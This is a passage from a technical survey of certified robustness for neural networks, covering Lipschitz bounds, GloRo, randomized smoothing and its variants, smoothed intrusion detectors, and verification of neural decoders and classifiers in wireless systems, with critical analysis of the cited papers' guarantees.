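One way to get an upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply the spectral norms of its layers' weight matrices. Each spectral norm is the largest factor by which that layer can lengthen a change in its input, measured in the l2 norm. A ReLU never increases the distance between two values, so it contributes a factor of 1.

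In the worked network, the first layer turns a change (a, b) into (a + b, a − b), which is √2 times as long. The last layer adds the two ReLUs, and their sum can change by at most √2 times the length of the change in (h1, h2). The product is 2. Every point of the square lies within √2, or about 1.41, of the origin, where y is 3.5. Hence

y ≥ 3.5 − 2 × 1.41 ≈ 0.67

The constant of 2 is exact, since y falls by 2 per unit along the positive x1 axis. At (1.41, 0), which is inside the disc but outside the square, y is about 0.67. The gap between 0.67 and the true minimum of 1.5 therefore comes entirely from replacing the square with a disc. For a colour photograph with 3,072 numbers, an l2 ball needs a radius of about 55ε to contain the l-infinity ball of radius ε.

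Using the l-infinity norm throughout removes this mismatch but can make the product of the layer norms loose. Here each layer has a norm of 2, so the product is 4 and the bound is 3.5 − 4 = −0.5, the same as with intervals. The true l-infinity Lipschitz constant is 2, which would give exactly 1.5.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants overestimates the network's constant when one layer shrinks the direction that the previous layer stretches most. If one layer multiplies its two inputs by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10, together they leave positive inputs unchanged. The true constant is therefore 1, but the product is 10 × 10 = 100. These overestimates multiply over many layers, so the product is usually far too large to be useful for a network trained in the ordinary way.

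Designers who want Lipschitz certificates therefore keep the norms small during training or use layers whose norm cannot exceed 1. Programs usually compute a spectral norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose. The estimate rises towards the true norm, so stopping too early would understate the constant and make the certificate invalid.

### The certified radius and GloRo

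For a classifier with several labels, the certified radius at an input is the smallest safe distance over all rival labels:

r = min (fᵢ − fⱼ)/Lᵢⱼ, with the minimum over every rival j

Here fᵢ is the score of the chosen label, fⱼ is the score of a rival, and Lᵢⱼ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of fᵢ − fⱼ. If only a Lipschitz constant L for the whole vector of scores is available, √2 × L can replace Lᵢⱼ in the l2 norm.

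In 2021, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson built this rule into a network design called GloRo, short for "globally robust". It adds an extra label that means "not certified". To score this label, the network adds ε × Lᵢⱼ to the score of each label except the top one and takes the highest result. If the extra label scores highest overall, the network cannot rule out a different prediction within a distance of ε, so it abstains.

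For example, suppose the scores are 5.0 for "clear", 3.2 for "jammed" and 2.0 for "other interference", and every Lᵢⱼ is 2. With ε = 0.5, the two lower scores each increase by 1, so the extra label scores 4.2 and the model outputs "clear" with a certificate. With ε = 1, they increase by 2, so the extra label scores 5.2 and the model abstains. The certified radius is (5.0 − 3.2)/2 = 0.9.

Training treats the extra label like any other wrong label. Widening the model's margins or reducing its Lipschitz constants can lower the loss, so the model learns to be certifiable as well as accurate.

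### A global bound and a bound for one input

A proof of robustness around a test input covers only the neighbourhood of that input, so a verifier that certifies 55% of a test set has not certified the next input that arrives from the network. An operator could run the verifier on that input too, but this may take seconds or minutes. A global Lipschitz constant is the same for every input, so the operator computes it once before deployment. After that, certifying an input takes one run of the model, a subtraction and a division, so even a fast xApp could do it in time.

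Such a check is still useful if an attacker has already altered the input. If the attacker can move an input by at most ε, and the input that arrives has a certified radius greater than ε, then the original input is inside the certified region and has the same label. The attack has therefore not changed the model's answer, but that answer may still be wrong because the model may have misclassified the original.

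However, the attacker can try to make the model abstain by pushing an input towards a decision boundary. Moving an input by ε reduces its certified radius by at most ε, so an input that starts with a radius greater than 2ε keeps its certificate under attack, while one that starts between ε and 2ε may lose it. The operator needs a safe default for abstentions, such as leaving a cell switched on.

For models with few input variables, a verifier can also cover new inputs by proving a property over a large region in advance. The aircraft benchmark uses this approach on networks with five input variables. With thousands of variables, such regions are usually too large to verify, and a global Lipschitz constant is more practical.

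A global Lipschitz constant reflects the steepest part of the network, so it can certify too small a radius where the network is flat. If the worked network's formula also applies outside the square, y is 3.5 at both (−3, 0) and the origin, and the global constant gives both points a certified radius of 3.5/2 = 1.75. But both ReLUs are inactive within 2.12 of (−3, 0), so y is constant in that region, and the nearest point where y reaches zero is about 4.6 from (−3, 0).

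## Randomized smoothing: certificates that hold with a stated confidence

Randomized smoothing only needs to run the model, whereas deterministic verifiers depend on a network's design and tend to become slow or loose as it grows. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each copy and returns the most common label. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved how far an attacker can move the input without changing the outcome of this vote, a larger distance than earlier proofs had given.

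### From votes to a radius

Call the original model the base classifier f. The noise adds an independent random amount to every number in the input x, drawn from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ (sigma), the noise level. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give to x plus noise. For a neural network nobody can compute this probability exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

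1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and note the most common label, A.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many receive label A.
3. From this count, compute a lower limit p on the true probability of A. The limit may be too high with probability at most α (alpha), here 0.001.
4. If p is above ½, return label A with the certified radius R. Otherwise abstain.

The radius is

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

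where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of a bell curve lies. It is 0 for p = 0.5, about 1 for p = 0.84 and 2.33 for p = 0.99. Step 2 needs new copies because a label chosen for its success in one sample would look too popular in that same sample.

Suppose a jamming classifier labels 99,100 of the 100,000 copies "clear" at a noise level of 0.5. The lower limit is 0.99 and the l2 radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16, so the smoothed classifier returns "clear" for every input within that distance. With 51,000 "clear" votes the radius would be about 0.006, and with 50,400 the procedure would abstain.

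These steps assume that all the other votes could go to a single rival. If a separate upper limit q on the strongest rival's probability is available, a more general formula applies:

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

For p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, this gives 0.27 at the same noise level, about twice the 0.13 from the simpler formula.

### Why the worst case is a half-space

An attacker who changes x by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Given only that f returns A on at least a share p of the original cloud, the certifier must calculate the smallest share of the moved cloud on which f could return A.

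The worst possible f returns A at the points that lose the largest share of their probability when the cloud moves, and a rival label everywhere else. With Gaussian noise, the ratio of a point's new probability to its old one depends only on its position along the direction of δ. The worst f therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and returns A on the half-space that the cloud is moving away from.

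The half-space holds a share p of the original cloud, so its boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The attack moves the centre of the cloud towards the boundary by ‖δ‖, which leaves A with a share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ reverses Φ⁻¹ and turns a number of standard deviations back into a share. A keeps its majority as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the certified radius. In the jamming example, an attack of length 1 could cut the share for "clear" from 99% to 63% at worst. Any other f with the same original share would leave "clear" with at least as many votes.

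Nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote share alone, because f might be this worst case, as every linear classifier is. The linear model with 1,024 inputs had a score of 5ε, and its nearest boundary was at an l2 distance of 5ε. At a noise level of 5ε, 84% of the noisy copies keep their label, so the formula gives a radius of exactly 5ε. With a sample of 100,000 votes, one could prove a radius of about 4.9ε.

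The same example shows how noise can certify robustness even though it is bad at finding failures. Coin-toss noise of size ε almost never reached the boundary. Smoothing uses noise large enough to cross the boundary often, and the fraction of noisy samples that cross it gives a lower bound on its distance. The attack that changed all 1,024 numbers by ε has an l2 length of 32ε, far more than the radius this certificate covers.

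In 2019, two other groups restated the theorem in terms of Lipschitz constants. If h(x) is the exact probability that f returns A under noise, then Φ⁻¹(h(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, no matter how steep f is. The certified radius is again a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, and here the noise level determines the constant.

### What limits the radius

The certified radius is limited even when the vote is unanimous. If all n copies receive label A, the lower limit is α^(1/n). For 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, this is 0.99993, which caps the radius at 3.81σ. Using a million copies would raise the cap only to 4.35σ.

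Certifying a large radius therefore takes a high noise level, which also hides details the classifier needs. Cohen and colleagues measured this tradeoff on 500 ImageNet photographs, and the table gives the best noise level they found for each radius. An l2 change of 1 can alter one pixel value by its whole range, or 1,000 pixel values by 8 steps out of 255 each.

| Radius | Noise level σ | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Certified accuracy |
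|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but it is of little use for one trained without noise. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) smoothed two CIFAR-10 networks with noise of 0.5. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 41.4% for the network trained on noisy images and 0.8% for the one trained on clean images.

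### Three probabilities that are easy to confuse

A smoothing certificate involves several probabilities. For the jamming example with a radius of 1.16, they are:

| Probability | What varies at random | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Error probability α | The certifier's sample of noisy copies | At most 0.1% |
| Vote share | The noise added to this one input | At least 99% |
| Chance that a random perturbation within the radius changes g's label | The perturbation | 0 |

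The 0.1% is the chance of a misleading sample, not an attacker's chance of success. Unless the sample was misleading, no perturbation within the radius works. If it was, the true radius may be smaller than 1.16, and an attacker who finds a perturbation between the two radii can succeed every time. The error probability applies to each input separately, so among 10,000 certified inputs about ten could have overstated radii. Reducing this probability shrinks the certified radius only slightly. With α at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, 100,000 unanimous votes still certify 3.64σ.

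If "clear" is correct and gets 99% of the vote, the remaining 1% is the base classifier's failure rate under this noise, which is a measure of probabilistic robustness. It is not the smoothed classifier's error rate. The certificate is a much stronger statement about the smoothed classifier, because it covers every perturbation within the radius.

The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier's vote, not the base classifier f. An operator who certifies the vote but then runs f once on each input has no guarantee, and f could be wrong even on the unperturbed input x.

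In use, an operator can only approximate g by taking another, usually smaller, vote. The prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues abstains if the two leading labels are too close. On ImageNet with noise of 0.25, it abstained on 12% of photographs with 100 noisy copies of each, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this with a perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius, which may bring the vote close to a tie. The true winner stays the same, but the procedure will then often abstain.

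### Cutting the number of samples

Running a model 100,000 times for every input is slow, and several groups have tried to avoid it. One approach stops sampling once there are enough votes to decide the result, and keeps the guarantee by using confidence limits that stay valid whenever sampling stops. Lin and colleagues timed a 2024 method of this kind at 1.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 9.8 seconds for the standard procedure, with almost the same certified accuracy.

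Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, accept a weaker guarantee and train a second network to predict the vote share from the clean input, so a single run replaces 10,000. They measure how far its predictions exceed sampled lower limits on held-out inputs, then subtract a fixed safety margin from every later prediction. On four image datasets, certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of that achieved with full sampling.

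The main results use a margin that allows a 25% chance of overstating the vote share. That chance is an average over inputs, so the vote share for a few inputs could be overstated every time, and an attacker could look for those inputs. The proof also assumes that live inputs come from the same source as the held-out ones, and an attacker can break that assumption. Finally, the certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, whose label is certified to be constant within the radius. The operator actually runs the second network, which is an ordinary one and could still change its answer there.

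The method of Lin and colleagues replaces the guarantee with an estimate. It runs the model once, treats it as linear over the whole noise distribution, and derives an approximate distribution of the label probabilities. It then draws 100,000 samples from this approximation, which takes little time because sampling doesn't require running the model again. Lin and colleagues prove that the approximation is close when the noise changes the model's scores only slightly, but their confidence limit accounts only for chance in the draws, not for the remaining error in the approximation.

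Lin and colleagues' own results suggest that this error is large. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, their method certifies a majority for the correct label on 85.4% of images at a noise level of 0.5. Standard smoothing, which sampled 100,000 real votes per image, confirmed such a majority on only 8.4%. With that many votes, the lower limit is within about half a percentage point of the true share, so most of the majorities their method certified cannot exist. Their radii are estimates of a bound, like CLEVER scores, although they call them formal guarantees.

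### Discarding noisy copies

Noise can also produce impossible inputs, such as a negative error rate. Clipping every noisy copy to the valid range preserves the certificate, because the clipping counts as part of the base classifier. Discarding the impossible copies and counting votes only among the rest can invalidate the certificate.

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) gives an example with a single input number and noise of standard deviation 1. The system discards noisy copies between −1 and 1, labels those below −1 as 0, and labels those above 1 as 1. For an input of −0.1, label 0 receives 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the vote is tied at an input of 0, only 0.1 away, so the certificate covers some inputs that the vote labels 1.

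The half-space argument applies to the probability that a copy both survives and receives a given label, which is 18.4% for label 0 and 13.6% for label 1. Dividing both by the share of copies that survive doesn't change which label wins, but that share changes when the input moves, and the proof doesn't account for this. Putting 18.4% and 13.6% into the two-label formula gives a radius of exactly 0.1.

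Khilji and colleagues tested a published image classifier that discards noisy copies of an image on which it is less than 90% confident. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, counting votes among the remaining copies gave a certified accuracy of 60.1%. The correct calculation gave 32.0%, below the 39.2% for the same classifier without discarding. In a separate test, they confirmed that the label changed within the claimed radius for 12 of 128 images.

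They also prove that the usual formula remains valid if the set of permitted inputs is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two permitted inputs stays inside the set. Setting a separate minimum and maximum for each network measurement gives a convex set, but forbidding certain combinations of measurements may not.

### Smoothing a signal classifier

Kim and colleagues used smoothing to defend their modulation classifier by adding noisy copies of each signal to the training data. With a noise level of 0.001 or 0.005, the classifier was more accurate than the original at every attack strength they tried. They attribute the gain partly to the extra training data, since the network had more parameters than there were training signals. Noise of 0.01 improved accuracy under strong attacks but reduced it under weak ones.

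In use, the defended classifier labels 20 copies of each signal, with noise of 0.001 added, and takes a vote. Kim and colleagues describe two attacked signals, both of type QAM64. The attacker had altered one to look like the related type QAM16. The classifier labeled 14 of its copies QAM64 and 6 QAM16, which was too close for 95% confidence, so it abstained. The attacker had altered the other to look like 8PSK, but the classifier labeled all 20 copies QAM64, a result Kim and colleagues call certified with 95% confidence.

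That confidence applies only to which label would win at this one input if voting continued indefinitely. The paper does not compute a radius, but twenty unanimous votes at 95% confidence allow a radius of at most 0.0011. Kim and colleagues state attack strength relative to the background noise, so their attacks are hard to compare with this figure. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Randomized Smoothing*, attacked the same classifier design on the same dataset with l2 budgets from 0.005 to 0.03, the smallest of which is more than four times the radius.

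### Filtering before or after the noise

Zhang and colleagues noticed that the genuine signals have most of their energy at low frequencies, while perturbations from the standard attacks FGSM and PGD spread across the spectrum. They combine smoothing with a filter that blocks high frequencies, which should remove more of the perturbation than of the signal.

If the filter comes after the noise, the radius formula stays the same, because the filter counts as part of the base classifier. If it comes before the noise, the radius must be divided by the filter's Lipschitz constant. A filter that amplifies no frequency has a constant of at most 1, so it does not reduce the radius.

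The benefit of filtering depends on the signal. Zhang and colleagues measure it with the signal-to-perturbation ratio, the signal's energy divided by the perturbation's. After filtering, the ratio averaged 15.6 decibels, so the signal had about 36 times the perturbation's energy. The ratio was 17.4 decibels for BPSK, a simple digital modulation, but only 8.9 for single-sideband AM, an analogue type. The filter helped the attacker on single-sideband signals because it cut their energy by 9.8 decibels and the perturbation's by only 3.0.

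Across the attack strengths tested, filtering and noise together raised accuracy under attack by an average of 19.4% for FGSM and 18.2% for PGD. The filter probably accounts for most of this gain, since training on filtered signals alone raised accuracy under attack by about 20% on average. An adaptive attacker could keep the perturbation within the low frequencies that pass through the filter.

The certified radii are probably too small to cover these attacks. The certificates use 10,000 noisy copies, α = 0.001 and σ = 0.001. If σ is the standard deviation, as in the paper's formula, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only 0.0032, which is less than the weakest attack's budget of 0.005. But the paper once calls 0.001 the variance of the noise. The standard deviation would then be 0.032 and the largest possible radius 0.10, enough to cover every attack tested, although few signals might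 receive a unanimous vote with that much noise.

### Smoothing intrusion detectors

A radio signal is a series of similar numbers, so the same noise level suits all of them. But an intrusion detector may combine connection duration, packet counts and the gaps between packets. Noise that barely affects one of these features can make another meaningless. *BARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) therefore learns a separate noise distribution for each feature. It first adjusts the relative amounts of noise across features and then the overall scale.

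The simplest case is Gaussian noise with a separate level for each feature. Dividing each feature by its noise level reduces this to standard smoothing, so the same proof applies. In the original units, the certified region is a stretched ball. With a vote share of 0.99 and noise levels of 0.5 and 0.05, the region extends 1.16 along the first feature and 0.116 along the second.

Wang and colleagues summarise such a region by its average extent over all features and call this the radius, which here would be 0.64. An attacker who changes only the second feature, by 0.2, is well within 0.64 but outside the certified region. The average is useful for comparing two certificates for the same detector, but the operator cannot compare it with an attacker's l2 budget. That comparison requires the extent in each feature.

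BARS works with three different detectors because, like all smoothing, it needs only their outputs. Kitsune learns from normal traffic and flags anything unusual, CADE detects kinds of traffic absent from its training data, and ACID sorts traffic into known types of attack. Certifying live traffic with BARS took 99% less time on average than with complete verifiers.

*MARS* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2024; longer version in *ACM Transactions on Privacy and Security*, 2025) extends this approach by using the gradient of the vote share as well as the share itself. The gradient rules out some of the worst-case classifiers, which can enlarge the certified region. The method also certifies regions in other norms, with a different noise distribution for each.

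The improvement over BARS was uneven. For CADE trained on one dataset, the average radius rose 94% for password-guessing attacks on the SSH remote-login service, but only about 0.2% for normal traffic and for a flooding attack. All of CADE's test inputs stayed certified up to a radius of 0.4, while certified accuracy with earlier methods began to fall sharply just above 0.15.

The attack tests used ACID and malicious traffic from botnets. With an l2 budget of 1.0, PGD succeeded less often against MARS than against the undefended detector, and accuracy was 13.8% higher. Some of ACID's certified radii extend to about 1.5, so ACID is the only one of these network models whose certificates appear to reach the strength of the attacks tested. Huang and colleagues show the certified share at each radius only as a curve. Because they too assign a separate extent to each feature, an overall radius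 above 1.0 may not cover every l2 perturbation of length 1.0.

The same tests show that a certification method can fail to improve accuracy under attack. Against an attack limited in the l1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, MARS was 10.0% more accurate than the undefended detector and 10.1% more accurate than BARS, so BARS must have done slightly worse than no defence.

The extents for single features also show that ACID was most sensitive to features based on the time between packets and least sensitive to those based on the length of outgoing packets. An intruder can change the timing simply by waiting before sending the next packet.

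Delaying packets changes many features together, and inserting a dummy packet changes the sequence itself. In *CertTA*, Yan, Liu and colleagues therefore build the smoothing samples by padding packets, delaying them and inserting dummies, as an attacker would. In tests on six traffic classifiers and two datasets, they report much stronger guarantees than earlier methods gave against three attacks that combine such changes. An operator can compare limits on padding, delay and extra packets directly with what an intruder can do, which is much harder with a radius in normalised features.

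## Certificates for neural networks in wireless systems

Limits on padding and delay describe what an intruder can do to network traffic. On a radio link, the corresponding quantities are the noise strength and the error left after the receiver estimates the channel. Someone has to turn these quantities into a region of inputs before a verifier can prove anything about a neural network in a radio, and the guarantee depends heavily on how they do it.

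### A decoder that rebuilds images

In *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) carry out every step for a system that sends small photographs by radio. A conventional system compresses an image and then adds a code that protects it against errors. Here one neural network, the encoder, does both jobs and turns the image into a list of symbols. A second network, the decoder, turns the received symbols back into an image. Engineers train the two networks together, with simulated noise added to the symbols. This training makes images good on average but doesn't limit how bad a single image can get.

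Each symbol is a pair of numbers that sets the amplitude and phase of the radio wave, and can be drawn as a point on a plane. The largest of the three decoders has about 143,000 parameters. It receives 256 symbols, or 512 numbers, and produces the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 photograph. The property to prove is that the mean error stays within a limit τ (tau):

(1/n) Σ |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ| ≤ τ

Here x is the original image, x̂ is the decoder's version, and n is the number of pixel values, each between 0 and 1. Engineers usually judge image quality by squared errors, but absolute errors are easier for a verifier to handle. Because |r| = ReLU(r) + ReLU(−r), the error calculation can be added to the network as one more layer.

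Existing verifiers could not handle two parts of the decoder. One is PReLU, a variant of ReLU that multiplies negative inputs by a small learned slope a instead of returning 0. The lower line for a ReLU may have a slope of 0, but for a PReLU that line would lie above the true output when inputs are negative, making the proof unsound. Le and colleagues prove that any slope from a to 1 gives a valid lower line. Using ReLUs instead would have avoided the problem but raised the mean error by 23% to 29%.

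The other part is a layer that enlarges the image. Le and colleagues replaced it with a simpler one that copies each value and then filters the result, and retrained the decoder. Image quality hardly changed, but the certificates apply to this version and not the original design.

### From signal-to-noise ratio to a box

The signal-to-noise ratio is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. A ratio of 10 decibels (dB) means that the signal is 10 times as strong, and 30 dB means 1,000 times. The encoder scales its symbols to an average power of 1, so a ratio of γ decibels fixes the standard deviation of the noise on each axis:

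σ = √(1/(2 × 10^(γ/10)))

Gaussian noise has no largest value, so Le and colleagues cut it off at three standard deviations. At 30 dB, each of the 512 received numbers may then differ from the transmitted one by up to 0.067. At 10 dB, the difference can be up to 0.67, almost as large as a typical transmitted number.

The radio channel also shifts the phase of the wave, which rotates every symbol about the origin. The receiver estimates this rotation from known reference signals and reverses it, but a small error remains. If the error is at most δ (delta) in either direction, it moves a symbol of length |s| by up to

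2 sin(δ/2) |s|

A rotation error of 10 degrees moves a symbol of length 1 by 0.174, more than twice the noise allowance at 30 dB. A stronger transmitter does not help, because the rotation moves a stronger symbol proportionally further.

The simplest description of both effects is an interval around each received number, wide enough to cover the noise and the rotation together. With these intervals, the certified error of the smallest decoder at 30 dB rose from 0.10 with no phase error to 0.59 with a phase error of 10 degrees. Le and colleagues conclude that on a strong link the certificate depends more on the accuracy of the channel estimate than on transmit power.

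### One rotation shared by all symbols

Le and colleagues assume that the channel stays constant during a transmission, so all the symbols turn through the same angle. Separate intervals are sound, but they also allow cases that this assumption rules out, such as one symbol turning 10 degrees clockwise while the next turns 10 degrees anticlockwise.

Suppose two transmitted symbols are both (1, 0), and a unit in the decoder subtracts the second coordinate of one from that of the other. A rotation by θ changes both second coordinates to sin θ, so their difference is 0 at any angle. If the verifier instead gives each coordinate a separate interval from −0.174 to 0.174, it has to allow for a difference of up to 0.35.

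The remedy is to describe the rotation only once. With a = cos θ and b = sin θ, a rotation turns the symbol (u, v) into

(au − bv, bu + av)

For a given image, u and v are known, so both results are weighted sums of a and b. A linear layer in front of the decoder can compute all 512 rotated numbers from a and b. The verifier's input then consists of a (between cos δ and 1), b (between −sin δ and sin δ) and 512 noise intervals, which stay separate because the noise on each axis is independent. In the example, both second coordinates are now b, so their difference is b − b = 0.

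Linear bounds can exploit this. Interval bounds lose the connection at the next layer, and in these experiments they certified nothing.

For the smallest decoder at 20 dB, a phase error of 10 degrees raised the certified error from 0.32 to 0.52 when the verifier used separate intervals, but only to 0.33 when it used a shared rotation. Much of the apparent harm from phase errors therefore came from how the verifier represented them. This weakens the advice to improve the channel estimate before the transmit power, at least for errors of up to 10 degrees.

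### Training the decoder to be certifiable

The large decoder also needed different training. GloRo normally adds a "not certified" label to a classifier, but a decoder has no labels, so Le and colleagues instead added a penalty on the Lipschitz constant to the training loss. This cut the large decoder's constant from 215.6 to 25.5 but also reduced image quality. The table shows the certified mean error at 30 dB with no phase error.

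| Decoder | Parameters | Symbols | Ordinary training | GloRo training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 7,700 | 32 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Medium | 29,100 | 192 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Large | 143,400 | 256 | above 1 | 0.08 |

A bound above 1 is useless because no pixel value can be wrong by more than 1. At 10 dB, the large decoder's bound was still 0.85 after GloRo training.

The Lipschitz constant would be a poor certificate by itself. At 30 dB, the corners of the noise region are 1.52 from the transmitted symbols in the l2 norm. A constant of 25.5 then allows the image to change by up to 38.7, or a root-mean-square change of 0.70 per pixel value. Linear bounds on the same decoder limit the mean error to 0.08. The smaller constant helps indirectly, because the linear bounds overestimate less when the decoder amplifies its input less.

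Le and colleagues tested the verifier on 350 cases, combining ten photographs, five signal-to-noise ratios from 10 to 30 dB and seven limits from 0.25 to 0.40. All cases allowed a phase error of 10 degrees. With GloRo training, the verifier proved 19 cases using separate intervals and 192 (55%) using a shared rotation. Without GloRo training, it proved none.

A photograph certified at the limit of 0.25 is also certified at the other six limits, so the 192 cases could come from as few as 28 of the 50 combinations of photograph and noise level. The limits are also loose. If a receiver ignored the radio signal and displayed plain grey, its mean error would average about 0.25 or less over CIFAR-10 and never exceed 0.5 for any picture, so a certified limit of 0.40 does not guarantee a recognisable picture. The bounds of 0.08 on strong links are far more informative.

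### How often the noise stays in the region

Three standard deviations cover 99.73% of the noise on one axis. As Le and colleagues point out, this figure does not apply to all the axes together. The large decoder has 512 of them, and if the noise on each is independent, the chance that all 512 numbers stay within their limits is

0.9973⁵¹² ≈ 0.25

About three in four transmissions therefore fall outside the region, where the certificate does not apply. The decoder's errors on them are probably still small, since on average only 1.4 of the 512 numbers are out of range, usually by a little. But that is a guess about the decoder's behaviour, and the certificate was meant to make such guesses unnecessary. For the small decoder, with 64 axes, a transmission has an 84% chance of falling inside the region.

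The proof shows that if the received symbols are in the region, the error is below the bound. It does not give the probability that the symbols are in the region, which depends on the radio channel and which no verifier can check. An engineer needs both the proof and that probability to say anything about the link. For a given photograph at 30 dB with no phase error, together they imply that the error will be below the bound at least 25% of the time.

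A larger region would make that claim much stronger. Limits of 3.9 standard deviations would contain all the noise 95% of the time, and limits of 4.3 would contain it 99% of the time. The existing proofs already show the effect of enlarging the region, because a box of three standard deviations at one signal-to-noise ratio is the same size as a box of 3.9 at a ratio 2.3 dB higher. A bound computed for a 27.7 dB link therefore holds with 95% coverage on a 30 dB link.

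A box also fits this noise poorly. The noise falls outside the box in three-quarters of transmissions, yet the box's corners lie 68σ from the centre, nearly three times as far as the noise normally reaches. An l2 ball with a radius of 24.3σ would contain the noise 99% of the time. Linear bounds also work over l2 balls, so a ball might give both better coverage and a lower bound.

The region models noise, but the proof covers any perturbation inside it, including one caused by an attacker's signal. That signal adds to noise that already takes up part of the allowed perturbation. An attacker can also concentrate power on a few symbols and push them far outside their intervals. The certificate therefore gives no guarantee against a hostile transmitter with a given amount of power.

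It also assumes that the receiver corrects the signal's amplitude exactly. On the radio link that Le and colleagues tested, the noise allowance was about 0.09 per axis. A 5% amplitude error would shift a symbol of length 1 by 0.05, which is more than half of that allowance.

### The test over the air

For this test, Le and colleagues connected two software-defined radios, which process signals in software, and sent 300 trial frames to measure the link. The signal-to-noise ratio was 27.4 dB, and the phase error was at most 5.4 degrees in 99% of the measurements. They then computed a bound for each of ten photographs, one from each CIFAR-10 class, and sent each photograph 30 times. The largest error was 0.082, for a photograph with a bound of 0.128. Each photograph's largest observed error was between 38% and 65% of its bound.

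These results are consistent with the certificate, but they amount to little more than ten observations because the 30 errors for each photograph were almost identical, with the maximum at most 0.0001 above the 99th percentile. Since fresh noise made little difference, most of the error probably came from the decoder's imperfect reconstruction. As the linear model showed, random noise rarely comes close to the worst case in 512 dimensions, so the test gives little information about how much worse the error could get.

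A successful test also cannot confirm that the region describes the channel correctly. The radios spread the symbols over 256 narrow frequency bands, and Le and colleagues measured the phase error in each band. If the errors differ between bands, they do not form one shared rotation, so a proof based on two numbers does not cover them. A proof that used a separate interval for each band would cover them.

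A limit on the mean error also allows large local errors. Le and colleagues motivate certificates with the example of a car that misjudges an obstacle in a degraded image. With a mean error of 0.128, an 11 × 11 pixel patch of a 32 × 32 photograph could turn from white to black if the rest of the image were perfect. Guarding against the car's mistake would require a limit on the error in each part of the image, or a proof about the car's decision.

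Le and colleagues suggest that a receiver could recompute its certificate whenever the link changes, because computing a bound takes only about 0.1 seconds. But the calculation needs the original image and the transmitted symbols, which a receiver in use doesn't have. It could repeat the calculation for a stored set of test images, which would show how well the decoder performs on those images under the new conditions. Even that would be slow compared with the link, which sends a frame in about 0.3 milliseconds.

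### Classifying images over an attacked link

*Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) studies semantic communication under attack. In semantic communication, the sender transmits only the information that the receiver needs for its task, which here is to name the object in an image. An encoder compresses the image to 16, 32 or 64 numbers, a decoder rebuilds it, and a classifier labels the result. The three networks have about 160,000 parameters in total. A program called VScan joins them into one network and passes it to a verifier, either α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT.

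The property is that the label stays the same as for the clean image. It does not have to be the right label, and the classifier is wrong on about 12% of the clothing images and 20% of the photographs even without interference. The perturbation set has three parts:

- blur, described by a single number for its strength, which saves the verifier from treating every pixel separately
- channel noise of up to three standard deviations on each transmitted number
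- noise from an attacker, within a power limit

The attacker does not know which image is being sent. They train a small network, the generator, to turn random numbers into noise patterns that disrupt many images and resemble ordinary channel noise. VScan computes the range of each noise value for random numbers in a given interval, and the verifier then accounts for every combination of values in those ranges.

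A proof therefore covers every pattern this generator can produce from that interval, plus some it cannot. The proof does not cover an attacker who trains a different generator, unless the new noise falls within the same ranges. For the photographs, an interval could be as narrow as −0.91 to −0.89, out of a full range of −1 to 1.

Le and colleagues tested 600 properties. VScan proved 263 of them, or 44%, and attacks broke 291. Photographs were much more vulnerable than clothing images: attacks broke 232 of 300 properties for photographs and 59 of 300 for clothing. Another experiment varied how many numbers the encoder sends. These are the results with NeuralSAT, for 300 properties in each row:

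| Numbers sent | Proved | Broken by attack | Undecided | Share that may be robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 150 | 105 | 45 | 50% to 65% |
| 32 | 13 | 95 | 192 | 4% to 68% |
| 64 | 1 | 94 | 205 | 0.3% to 69% |

The table shows that sending fewer numbers makes the system easier to verify, but it does not support Le and colleagues' conclusion that this makes the system more secure. When the encoder sent more numbers, attacks succeeded slightly less often, and the verifier produced no proofs because it ran out of time. A designer who needs a proof has a good reason to send 16 numbers rather than 64.

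### Antennas, channel codes and transmit power

A base station with many antennas can save energy by using only some of them at a time, and a neural network can choose which. *Certified Robustness of Antenna Selecting Neural Networks for Massive MIMO Wireless Communications* (Kim, Lim and Choi, 2025) certifies such a network against input changes of bounded size. Such a bound can cover both measurement errors and deliberate changes if they are small enough. It is poorly suited to the earlier case of a hacked phone, whose owner can make large changes to a few entries.

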